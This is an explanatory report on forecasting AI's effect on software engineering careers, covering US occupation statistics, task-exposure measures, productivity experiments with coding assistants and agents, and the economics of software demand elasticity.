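# Forecasting how AI will change software engineering careers, and why ten-year predictions are unreliable

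## What is a software engineering career, and what exactly is being forecast?

Software engineering is the work of designing, building, testing and maintaining computer programs. AI tools that write code have spread through the profession since 2021. Since late 2022, employment of its youngest members in the United States has fallen, while employment of experienced engineers has held up. Students choosing a degree and firms planning their hiring want to know what the profession will look like in 2030 or 2035, but the confident forecasts they find contradict each other. This is partly real disagreement, but much of it arises because forecasters are predicting different things. Some mean the number of jobs, some mean the work engineers do each day, and others mean whether new graduates can enter the profession.

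### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a single piece of work, such as correcting an error in a program. A job is a position with an employer and consists of many tasks. An occupation is a category statisticians use to group jobs with similar tasks. AI tools act on tasks, employers hire people into jobs, and most published figures are about occupations. Almost every forecast therefore has to draw conclusions about one level from evidence about another, and many of the mistakes happen in that step.

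One such bundle is *Computer Programmers* in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations task by task. The entry lists 17 tasks. Writing and rewriting programs has the highest importance score (86), followed by correcting errors (85). Lower-scored tasks include asking managers and engineers what a program is meant to do, documenting it so that others can follow it, reviewing other programmers' work and training subordinates. A machine that wrote and rewrote programs perfectly would still leave most of these tasks undone, though it might take over most of the working hours, since the scores measure importance rather than time.

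US statistics split the people who make software into two main occupations. Software developers work out what users need, design an application and plan how its pieces fit together. Computer programmers write the code and, in O*NET's definition, "work from specifications" that developers or others draw up.

According to *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), software developers held 1,717,800 jobs in 2025. Their median annual wage in May of that year was $135,980, compared with $50,980 for all occupations. A tenth of developers earned less than $82,460, and a tenth earned more than $214,670. BLS often combines developers with software testers, which raises the count to 1,905,400, so a forecast's starting number depends on whether it includes testers.

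Programmers are a much smaller group. BLS's *Computer Programmers* lists 121,200 jobs in 2024, down 62 percent from the 320,100 in BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. The 2011 figure excludes the self-employed, so the true drop is a little larger.

The decline in computer programmers is partly a change of label. BLS notes that the duties of programmers and software developers overlap in some businesses, and that some programmers become developers with experience. At most software firms today, the same person designs a feature and writes its code, and the firm calls that person a developer or an engineer. A 2011 prediction that the number of computer programmers would shrink was correct for that job category, but it would have badly misled a student who wanted to program for a living.

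### The career ladder

Neither occupation is divided by seniority. A 22-year-old in a first job and an engineer with twenty years of experience each count as one software developer, so studies have to identify junior developers by age, job title or years of experience. Seniority is central to how firms organize engineers, though. Titles and the time between promotions vary, but the usual ladder runs from intern through junior, mid-level and senior to staff engineer.

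An intern is typically a student who spends a summer on one contained project with a mentor close by. A junior developer, in the first few years of paid software work, spends most of the week on small tasks that someone else has already described, such as fixing a bug, adding a field to a form or writing a missing test. A mid-level engineer takes a whole feature from description to release without much help and begins to review juniors' code. A senior developer is an experienced engineer whom the firm trusts to design systems, review others' work and decide what to build. Writing code may fill less than half of a senior's week, with the rest going to design documents, reviews, arguments about priorities and occasional nights repairing failed systems. Staff engineers work across several teams on choices that are hard to reverse, such as how the company stores its data, and some weeks they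 write no code at all. Many people are happy to stay at the senior level. The only advancement listed in the BLS profile is into management.

Software engineers also get most of their training in junior jobs. Suppose customers in one country see the wrong date on their invoices. A senior engineer describes the problem in two sentences and gives it to a junior, who searches unfamiliar code for the place where the program formats dates, changes a few lines, writes a test that would have caught the error, and submits a pull request (a proposed change that colleagues read before it joins the main program). The reviewer replies that the change will break a second program that reads the same date. The junior didn't know about the second program, and next time will look for one. A few years of such corrections build tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and find hard to write down,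 unlike the codified knowledge in textbooks and documentation.

Under this arrangement, the firm accepts slow work from the junior and gives up some of the senior's time. In return it gets a repaired invoice now and a more capable engineer later. Official statistics barely record this training. The BLS profile lists "None" under on-the-job training needed for competence. Small tasks that are clearly described and easy to check are good for teaching juniors, but they are also the easiest to hand to an AI tool.

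### From line completion to agents

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that appeared in 2021, suggested the next line or few lines while a person typed, and the person accepted or rejected them. ChatGPT followed in late 2022, and developers began to describe a problem in a chat window and copy the answer into their programs. Coding agents became common in 2025 and 2026. A person gives an agent a whole task, and it reads the existing files, edits them, runs the program and its tests, and tries again when something fails.

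Surveys show that daily use of agents is common among developers, but their estimates differ a great deal. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide, found that 90 percent used agents at work at least weekly in May to July 2026 and 68 percent used them daily. JetBrains sells coding tools, though it weights its sample to correct for familiarity with its own products. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports an April survey in which 40 percent of developers used agents daily. Among all respondents, daily use was 37 percent, up from 14 percent in 2025. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that the 2025 respondents are not a random sample, because Stack Overflow promotes that survey mainly through its own channels. The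 gap between 40 and 68 percent is probably due more to differences in who answered and what they counted as an agent than to the few months between the surveys.

### How researchers measure exposure

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do, or that people already use AI for. Researchers measure exposure by rating tasks or by studying what people ask AI systems to do.

The standard ratings come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They took the 19,265 tasks in O*NET and asked of each whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. Human raters and the model GPT-4 both gave labels. A task scores E1 if the model alone could do this, E2 if it would need additional software built around the model, and E0 if neither would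 help enough. Three measures of an occupation's exposure follow:

- α = the share of tasks rated E1
- β = the share rated E1, plus half the share rated E2
- ζ = the share rated E1, plus the whole share rated E2

The estimate depends heavily on the measure used. With human raters, the average occupation was 14 percent exposed on α, 30 percent on β and 46 percent on ζ. The paper lists other weaknesses. The raters knew language models well but knew little about most of the occupations, the 50 percent threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the analysis largely fails if jobs cannot be divided into separate tasks. The ratings are also based on the AI of 2023. For programming, the additional software hypothesized in E2 now exists as coding agents.

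Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took the other route in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). They start from the β ratings and check which of the feasible tasks appear often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that people hand over entirely get full weight, and tasks they work on with Claude get half. An occupation's observed exposure is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. For computer and mathematical occupations as a group, theoretical exposure was 94 percent and observed exposure was 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 percent.

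These figures come from 2025 usage of one company's models, before agents were as widespread as they are now. They are also based on matching conversations to tasks, and the user's occupation isn't known for certain, so an accountant who asks Claude to write a script adds to the measured exposure of programmers.

The full and half weights depend on whether AI does a task in place of a person (automating use) or helps a person do it (complementary use). Anthropic calls these automation and augmentation. In September 2025 it classed 77 percent of business use through its programming interface as automating, against about half of conversations in its chat product. The business share had dropped sharply by February 2026, and PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* attributes the drop to a shift in how workflows are classified. The measure needs careful handling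 because a change in classification can move it this much.

A label such as "automated" describes a task, but people tend to read it as a verdict on the whole job. An engineer who hands all test-writing to an agent has automated that task completely. If the engineer spends the time saved on design work that the firm wants more of, the automation has also complemented the engineer. Whether that happens depends on demand for software and on what else the engineer can do, and exposure scores measure neither.

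Exposure scores also assign the same number to every career level. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, which over-represents heavy users and computer workers, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that people with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. BLS now publishes its own exposure ratings, which combine five earlier measures, including the two above. Its guidance, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, states that a category "is not a forecast of employment growth or decline."

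### Four things to forecast

A forecast of software engineering careers may be about the number of jobs, pay, the content of the work, or how easy it is to enter the field. These are only loosely connected and can move in opposite directions.

There are far fewer computer programmers than in 2011, but the median programmer earned $100,390 in 2025, about twice the median for all US workers. Pay figures can also mislead, because the median can rise without anyone getting a raise. If five people on a team earn $90,000, $100,000, $130,000, $150,000 and $170,000, the median salary is $130,000. If the two lowest-paid people leave and the firm does not replace them, the median rises to $150,000, even if everyone else's salary stays the same.

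Ease of entry can also change while the number of jobs stays the same. The number of jobs at a firm changes by its hires minus its separations, which are workers who quit or are laid off. Suppose a firm with 100 engineers loses ten a year and normally replaces them with six juniors and four experienced people. If it hires ten experienced people one year, it still has 100 engineers but has hired no beginners. The same can happen nationally. BLS projects 10 percent growth for developers and testers from 2025 to 2035, with about 106,100 openings a year. Fewer than one in five of those openings come from growth. The rest replace people who leave, and the projection doesn't cover whether beginners will fill them.

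Unemployment is also a poor guide to how many people enter the career. Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations. Over the same period, however, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in those occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a result that is barely statistically significant. Young people who never get hired may go back to school or take other work, in which case they aren't counted as unemployed programmers.

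Developers' work can change even when the number of jobs doesn't. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20 percent of the execution decisions (how to do it). Over those seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent. The sessions cover one tool, and many were by people outside software, so they are weak evidence of how developers' work as a whole is changing.

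A projection is a calculation of what would happen if stated assumptions held. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes full employment in 2035 and technological progress in line with past experience, and BLS writes that the results are "not intended to be a forecast of what the future will be". A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, ideally with a probability, such as a 30 percent chance that software developers will hold fewer than 1.5 million US jobs in 2035. Anyone who quotes the BLS projection as a forecast leaves out its assumptions, including the disputed one that technology will advance at its usual pace.

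A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it is about. The BLS figures, published in August 2026, have a horizon of about nine years. Anthropic's survey asked Claude users a question with a one-year horizon, and over a third expected that by the end of that year AI would be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks on its own. It should be possible to check this by the middle of 2027 by asking them again.

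## How much more do developers produce with AI tools?

Most forecasts of software engineering careers start from an estimate of how much AI speeds developers up. Published estimates range from a 19 percent slowdown to a tripling of speed, partly because the tools improved faster than researchers could test them, and partly because researchers measured different things, from minutes per task to programs released. Even an exact figure would not be enough to predict what happens to jobs, which also depends on how much more software customers want when it gets cheaper.

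### Early trials of coding assistants

The best-known early experiment tested GitHub Copilot when it could do little more than complete lines. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 professional programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript and gave a random half of them Copilot. The Copilot group took about 56 percent less time. The task suited the tool because nobody had to understand existing code or get a colleague's approval. Other controlled experiments on isolated tasks found smaller gains, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the whole range as 21 to 56 percent.

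A laboratory speedup applies only to the work for which developers use AI. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) made a rough correction for this in *Who is using AI to code?* If developers use AI for 30 percent of their coding, a laboratory gain of 21 to 55 percent shrinks to an overall gain of 6 to 17 percent.

Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer then tested Copilot on ordinary work by giving it to a random subset of developers before the rest. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026) pooled the results for 4,867 developers and found that those using the assistant completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, giving a plausible range of about 6 to 46 percent, and the estimates from the individual experiments were less precise. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran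 the experiments themselves, and the researchers only analyzed the data.

### Experienced developers, slower and then probably faster

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, got the opposite result in a randomized trial from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects. Each developer listed tasks from their own to-do list, broken into pieces of an hour or two, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of the 246 tasks. Platformer noted that most participants used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running models of the Claude 3.5 generation.

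In METR's study, tasks took 19 percent longer when developers were allowed to use AI. The estimate is imprecise because the study had few developers, and the confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent longer. Afterwards, the developers mistakenly believed that AI had cut their time by about 20 percent.

That gap is a good reason to distrust surveys of how productive people feel. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but reported that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't have bothered to do by hand, such as making an attractive dashboard that their project didn't need. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains of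 any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR found public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

The 2025 result is now out of date as a measure of the tools, and METR had difficulty updating it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18 percent for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero change.

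Both estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did join said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, which tend to be the tasks where AI saves the most time. For example, if a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves one hour on eight of them and eight hours on the other two, the total falls from 100 hours to 76. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is 10 percent instead of 24. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to do half their tasks without AI. Timing became unreliable because developers often work on something else while waiting for an agent. METR considers it likely that developers were getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but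 calls its own data very weak evidence of how much more.

Researchers can avoid the refusals by comparing two AI models, so that nobody has to work without one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model (trains an existing model further), and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is only one task, and it suits AI because the program's speed is easy to measure. Still, Opus 4.6 was the newest model in the workplace data below, so those data probably understate what current tools can do.

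### The firm that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity by merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer per month, and it paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. He et al. obtained the company's internal records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

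The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The increase alone doesn't show how much AI contributed, because other things also changed, including the pressure to hit the target.

To separate out AI's part, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. If one developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while the colleagues go from 20 to 24, the developer's output grew 1.5 times and the colleagues' 1.2 times, and the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25. Their preferred model does this for everyone at once:

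log(monthly pull requests) = the developer's usual level + an effect for that month + 0.11 if the developer uses AI + 0.025 × log(1 + lines AI has written for that developer so far)

The 0.11 means that output jumps about 12 percent when a person starts using AI. The last term grows with use. At April 2026 levels of use, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, and since e^0.38 is 1.46, the estimated gain from AI was 46 percent. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 for all developers, whether or not they used the tools. Better models and AI reviewers may have caused it, but this method can't show whether they did. He and colleagues therefore put AI's true contribution between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. Two stricter statistical methods gave gains of only 14 to 18 percent, neither significant at the usual 5 percent level, though these methods tend to understate an effect that grows over time.

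The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't gaming the target by splitting work into smaller pull requests. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. New features and bug fixes grew at least as fast as routine maintenance. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, so the tool cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

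Inside the company, the heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5 to 26 percent, and light users gained nothing, though these differences may partly reflect productive people using AI more. The gain was 44 percent in projects begun since 2022 and 12 percent in older ones, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The smaller gain in older projects fits METR's 2025 trial, in which experts worked on mature code they already knew well.

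Human review did not keep up with the increase in pull requests. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, while automated AI review rose from 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weak evidence about slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, and He and colleagues had no data on outages.

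*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in human review in the public code of 224 organizations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no trace of AI. For contributors who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. The gap between ordinary AI-assisted changes and those with no trace of AI was much smaller, a median of 8 percentage points, and it disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

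He and colleagues regard their result as closer to an upper bound than an average, since few companies are this enthusiastic about AI or spend this much on tools. The result also measures only merged code, which may not become a product that anyone uses.

### From code written to software released

Software passes through several stages before it reaches users. Developers write lines of code in files and save them in bundles called commits, and one or more commits make up a pull request. Each project is stored in a repository, which the team periodically packages into a release, a version that people can install. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI at each of these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting code.

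They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active exactly a year earlier, because developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column is the sum of the effects of all three generations of tools.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working on their own | All together |
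|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

Lines of code are the least informative row, since agents write wordy code. The gains keep shrinking further down the table, and a developer who makes nearly three times as many commits puts out only 30 percent more releases. The release figure is less reliable than the others because most developers never publish a release and are left out of that row. The study is observational, so the adopters may have been entering a busy period anyway. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits,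 while Docker, a packaging tool, raised them by 23 percent. The lasting effect of AI agents on commits was several times larger than Docker's.

Demirer and colleagues explain the fall-off with a "weak link" model. Each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to build, and extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. In the version that best fits the autocomplete data, output at each stage is

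Y = (0.75 × X^−3 + 0.25 × H^−3)^(−1/3)

where X is the work arriving from the previous stage and H is human effort, both relative to their level before AI. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that the two inputs have to grow nearly in step. If X doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 43 percent. If X becomes infinite, Y still rises by only 59 percent. Starting from the 228 percent rise in lines of code, the formula gives rises of 54, 30, 19, 13 and 9 percent at the five later stages. The measured rises were 51, 36, 11, 14 and 10 percent.

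The model is a simplification, as its designers say, and they chose its two parameters to fit these same numbers, so the close match is not independent evidence for it. When fitted to the autocomplete data, the model predicts much smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than agents produced, probably because agents also do some of the later work, such as preparing the pull request. So the limit is moving toward the end of the process as the tools improve, and the gap between code and releases may narrow.

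Studies seem to conflict mostly because they measure different stages of software development. The company that ordered a doubling of output counted pull requests, a middle stage, and roughly doubled them. On GitHub, pull requests rose about 2.5 times among people who adopted every kind of tool, while releases rose 1.3 times. A manager who counts pull requests could therefore see a large change in a team's output when a customer waiting for new versions sees little.

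Even released software may find no users. Demirer and colleagues found that Apple's app store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000, and new apps in Google's store recovered modestly after a long decline. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025. It's unclear from the data whether many of the extra apps are poor or users can only discover so many new ones. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies, which a large share of engineers work on.

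The studies also disagree about why gains grow over time. A study by He and colleagues found that developers gained more as they accumulated AI-written code, but that AI users saw no extra gain after any of three major model releases. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks and saw their gains fall, level off and then climb sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 appeared in November 2025, which they attribute to better models rather than practice. Records from the company He and colleagues studied can't settle the question, since by the end only 36 developers there worked without AI, and a model that helped everyone at once would not show up as a gain for AI users. The cause matters for forecasting because gains from practice would level off as people learn the tools, while gains from better models would continue for as long as the models keep improving.

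### Do beginners or experts gain more?

Beginners gained more than experienced developers from the AI assistants of 2022 and 2023. In the three company experiments, less experienced developers adopted Copilot more readily and had larger gains, according to MIT Sloan. The natural explanation is that these assistants suggest standard code that experts already know but beginners don't.

The evidence on agents is more mixed. In the GitHub data, agents working alongside the developer raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active. Activity is a poor measure of experience, because a senior engineer who works mostly on private code looks inactive on public GitHub, so these figures don't show that beginners gain more. The larger percentage is also the smaller gain in commits. The least active quarter made about 0.4 commits a week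 before AI and gained less than one, while the most active made about 21 and gained roughly 13.

The company data are grouped by job title, which is a better measure. Output rose 27 percent among engineers below senior level, 42 percent among senior engineers and 39 percent among staff engineers, but the differences between these groups were not statistically significant. Output rose most among managers, by 86 percent, though they had written little code before. In reviewing earlier research, He and colleagues cite the GitHub study by Daniotti and colleagues as finding that gains went mostly to experienced developers. The evidence suggests that the beginners' advantage seen with assistants has shrunk or disappeared, but it is too limited to show that agents now favor experts.

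Programming experience is different from knowledge of the problem being solved. In its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic tried to measure knowledge of the problem by having a model rate how well each person understood the task. By this standard, a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner, while an accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce is an expert.

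Novices' sessions ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent at every level from intermediate up. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code in 19 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. An expert's instruction led the agent to take about twelve actions, and a novice's about five. Most of the benefit came from reaching a working grasp of the subject, and deep mastery added little. Profession made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time and people in other occupations 29 percent.

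Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits from a finding that almost anyone can program with it. A model judged both how expert people were and whether they succeeded, partly from the same signs, such as whether the person had to correct the agent. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code. The success rates don't measure how much the tool helped, because there is no data on the same people working without it. Novices may have gained more than experts even though the tool failed them more often.

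The result has both good and bad implications for junior developers. A new computer science graduate who joins a bank's payments team knows how to program but knows almost nothing about payments, so many of their first tasks are novice work in Anthropic's terms. If a working grasp of the subject is enough, a year on the team might close most of the gap, provided that handing work to an agent doesn't slow the learning. But the accountant from the example above already has that grasp, and the bank may no longer need a programmer for small scripts.

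## Why can higher productivity either create or remove software jobs?

If developers become twice as productive, their employers can make the same amount of software with half the people, or twice as much with all of them. The outcome depends largely on how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper. Economists studied this question in older industries long before AI coding tools appeared, and a short formula summarizes the main idea.

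### The employment formula

The version of the model below follows *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), in which James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, applied the model to cloth, steel and cars. It assumes that labor is the only cost of making software and that competition forces firms to pass all savings on to customers. A is output per worker, w is the wage, and e is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent.

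1. One unit of software takes 1/A of a worker's time, so it costs w/A, and competition pushes the price down to p = w/A. If A doubles and the wage stays the same, the price halves.
2. Purchases vary as p^(−e). Since the price varies as 1/A, purchases vary as A^e.
3. The number of workers needed is purchases divided by output per worker, so jobs vary as A^e / A = A^(e−1).

For a doubling of productivity (A = 2), the formula gives:

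| Elasticity | Price | Purchases | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | halves | 1.41 times as many | 71 percent of the old number |
| 1 | halves | 2 times as many | 100 percent |
| 1.5 | halves | 2.83 times as many | 141 percent |

After the same improvement in tools, an industry with 1,000 developers would end up with about 710, 1,000 or 1,410 of them, depending on whether the elasticity of demand (e) is below, equal to or above 1. Bessen concludes from this that faster technical change creates jobs faster if demand is elastic (e above 1). So the speed of AI improvement affects how much employment changes, but not whether it grows or shrinks.

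### What the formula leaves out

Software has other costs besides developers, such as servers, sales staff and the AI tools themselves. If developers account for half the price and the other costs don't change, doubling their output cuts the price by only a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, purchases rise by 54 percent, and the industry needs only 77 percent as many developers as before. Jobs would hold steady only if the elasticity were about 2.4.

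Market power also makes job losses more likely, because a firm with few competitors can keep its price where it was and take the savings as profit. In that extreme case, customers buy no more than before, and doubling productivity halves the jobs whatever the elasticity of demand. Prices also fall less if developers' wages rise along with their output. New kinds of software make job losses less likely, because they increase purchases at every price. Bessen notes that past predictions of technological unemployment reliably missed major new uses of technology.

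The formula also assumes that AI makes a human worker more productive, but an AI system might fill the position instead. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulated labor market in which AI workers compete with people for jobs. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula predicts more human jobs, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, and reduced hiring accounted for more of the lost jobs than layoffs did. At elasticities of 4 and 8, unemployment rose by less than one point. AI did about a third of the work in each case, but firms facing strong demand gave it new positions instead of existing ones. The exact numbers depend on the simulation's setup, but they are a good reason not to treat an elasticity of 1 as a safe dividing line between job gains and job losses.

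### Bottlenecks

The A in the formula is output over the whole working week, which rises much less than coding speed. Suppose a developer spends 30 of every 100 minutes coding, and a tool makes coding five times faster. Coding now takes 6 minutes and everything else still takes 70, so the same work takes 76 minutes. Output per hour rises by a factor of 100/76, or 32 percent. Even if coding became instant, the other 70 minutes would limit the increase to 43 percent.

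If productivity rises 32 percent, the employment formula gives 87 percent of the original number of jobs at an elasticity of 0.5 and 115 percent at an elasticity of 1.5. Bottlenecks limit the productivity gain, so they shrink both the job losses that pessimists expect and the job gains that optimists expect.

The 30 percent is only an illustration, and the true share is uncertain. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a 2019 paper which found that estimates of developers' coding time ranged from 9 to 61 percent. Instant coding would raise output by 10 percent at the low end and 156 percent at the high end. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) uses a language model to score job descriptions for positions that started before Copilot's business launch. Writing, testing, documenting, explaining and debugging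 code made up 47 percent of software engineers' described duties. The share of duties isn't the share of hours, but if the two were equal, making all of those tasks instant would raise output by 89 percent.

These calculations all assume that the rest of the job takes as long as before. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that most of it will. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it, and say AI has shortened only the building. People still have to understand the system and answer for what they ship, and they think norms and law can preserve that requirement even if the technical obstacles disappear. The small rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues measured on GitHub fits this account.

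But agents already run tests and prepare pull requests, so some of the other 70 minutes are shrinking too. AI can also add to them. If checking machine-written code adds ten minutes of review, the total is 86 minutes and the productivity gain drops from 32 to 16 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that faster coding alone can raise productivity only so far, but it is much less certain that this limit will stay the same for ten years.

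### How much more software will people buy?

In the industries Bessen studied, demand was very elastic at first and hardly elastic at all later. His rough estimates are:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per worker in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times as many workers. Later, productivity kept rising but employment fell. US makers of broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused part of that drop.

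Bessen's explanation is that customers have many possible uses for a product, each worth a different amount, and they buy it for every use worth more than the price. Imagine 100 possible uses for a small program, worth $1, $2, $3, up to $100. At a price of $80, customers buy 20 programs. If labor is the only cost, the work in each program is proportional to its price, so total employment is proportional to 20 × 80 = 1,600. If productivity doubles, the price falls to $40, customers buy 60 programs, and employment rises by half, to 60 × 40 = 2,400. If productivity doubles again, the price falls to $20, customers buy 80, and employment falls by a third, back to 80 × 20 = 1,600. The second doubling removes jobs because customers had already bought the software for most of their uses.

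Cloth took more than a century to reach that point. But unmet needs shrink as prices fall, so if AI cuts the cost of software quickly, saturation could come much sooner. This is partly why Bessen limits his own analysis to the next ten or twenty years.

*Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for software. It measures productivity as US software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, which grew 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Output grew faster, at about 9.3 percent a year, and the country has gained over 400,000 developers since ChatGPT appeared. Bessen concludes that demand for software has been elastic for decades. He warns that it could become satiated, as demand for cloth did, if customers stopped wanting new or improved products.

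These growth rates don't give a reliable elasticity, because falling prices didn't cause all the growth in output. Smartphones, cloud computing and rising incomes would have led people to buy more software even at constant prices. If falling prices had caused all the growth, the elasticity would be between about 1.6 (9.3 / 6.0) and 2.4 (9.3 / 3.9), so the true figure is probably lower and could be below 1. Any error in the price index used to adjust for price changes also distorts both output and productivity. Bessen calls the data since 2022 "only suggestive".

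Narayanan and Kapoor also describe demand for software as highly price elastic. They point out that software output has grown a millionfold, whereas people can eat only so much food, which is why mechanization reduced farm employment. They offer no estimate of the elasticity, and their long-run comparison has the same weakness as Bessen's data. App stores provide some evidence against them, since new apps multiplied without any rise in total use. But consumer apps are a poor guide to the whole market, because their use may be limited by people's attention. A 20-person wholesaler that could never afford custom stock-control software might well buy it at a tenth of the price. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) rightly treats the matter as an open empirical question.

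The elasticity of demand for software is very poorly known. Neither Bessen nor Narayanan and Kapoor estimate it. The growth of the past two decades makes a value above 1 plausible for that period, but there is little basis for predicting it after several more years of falling costs. It probably also differs between types of software, such as games and payroll systems. Anyone who forecasts the number of software jobs assumes a value for it, explicitly or implicitly.

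### Which tasks AI takes over

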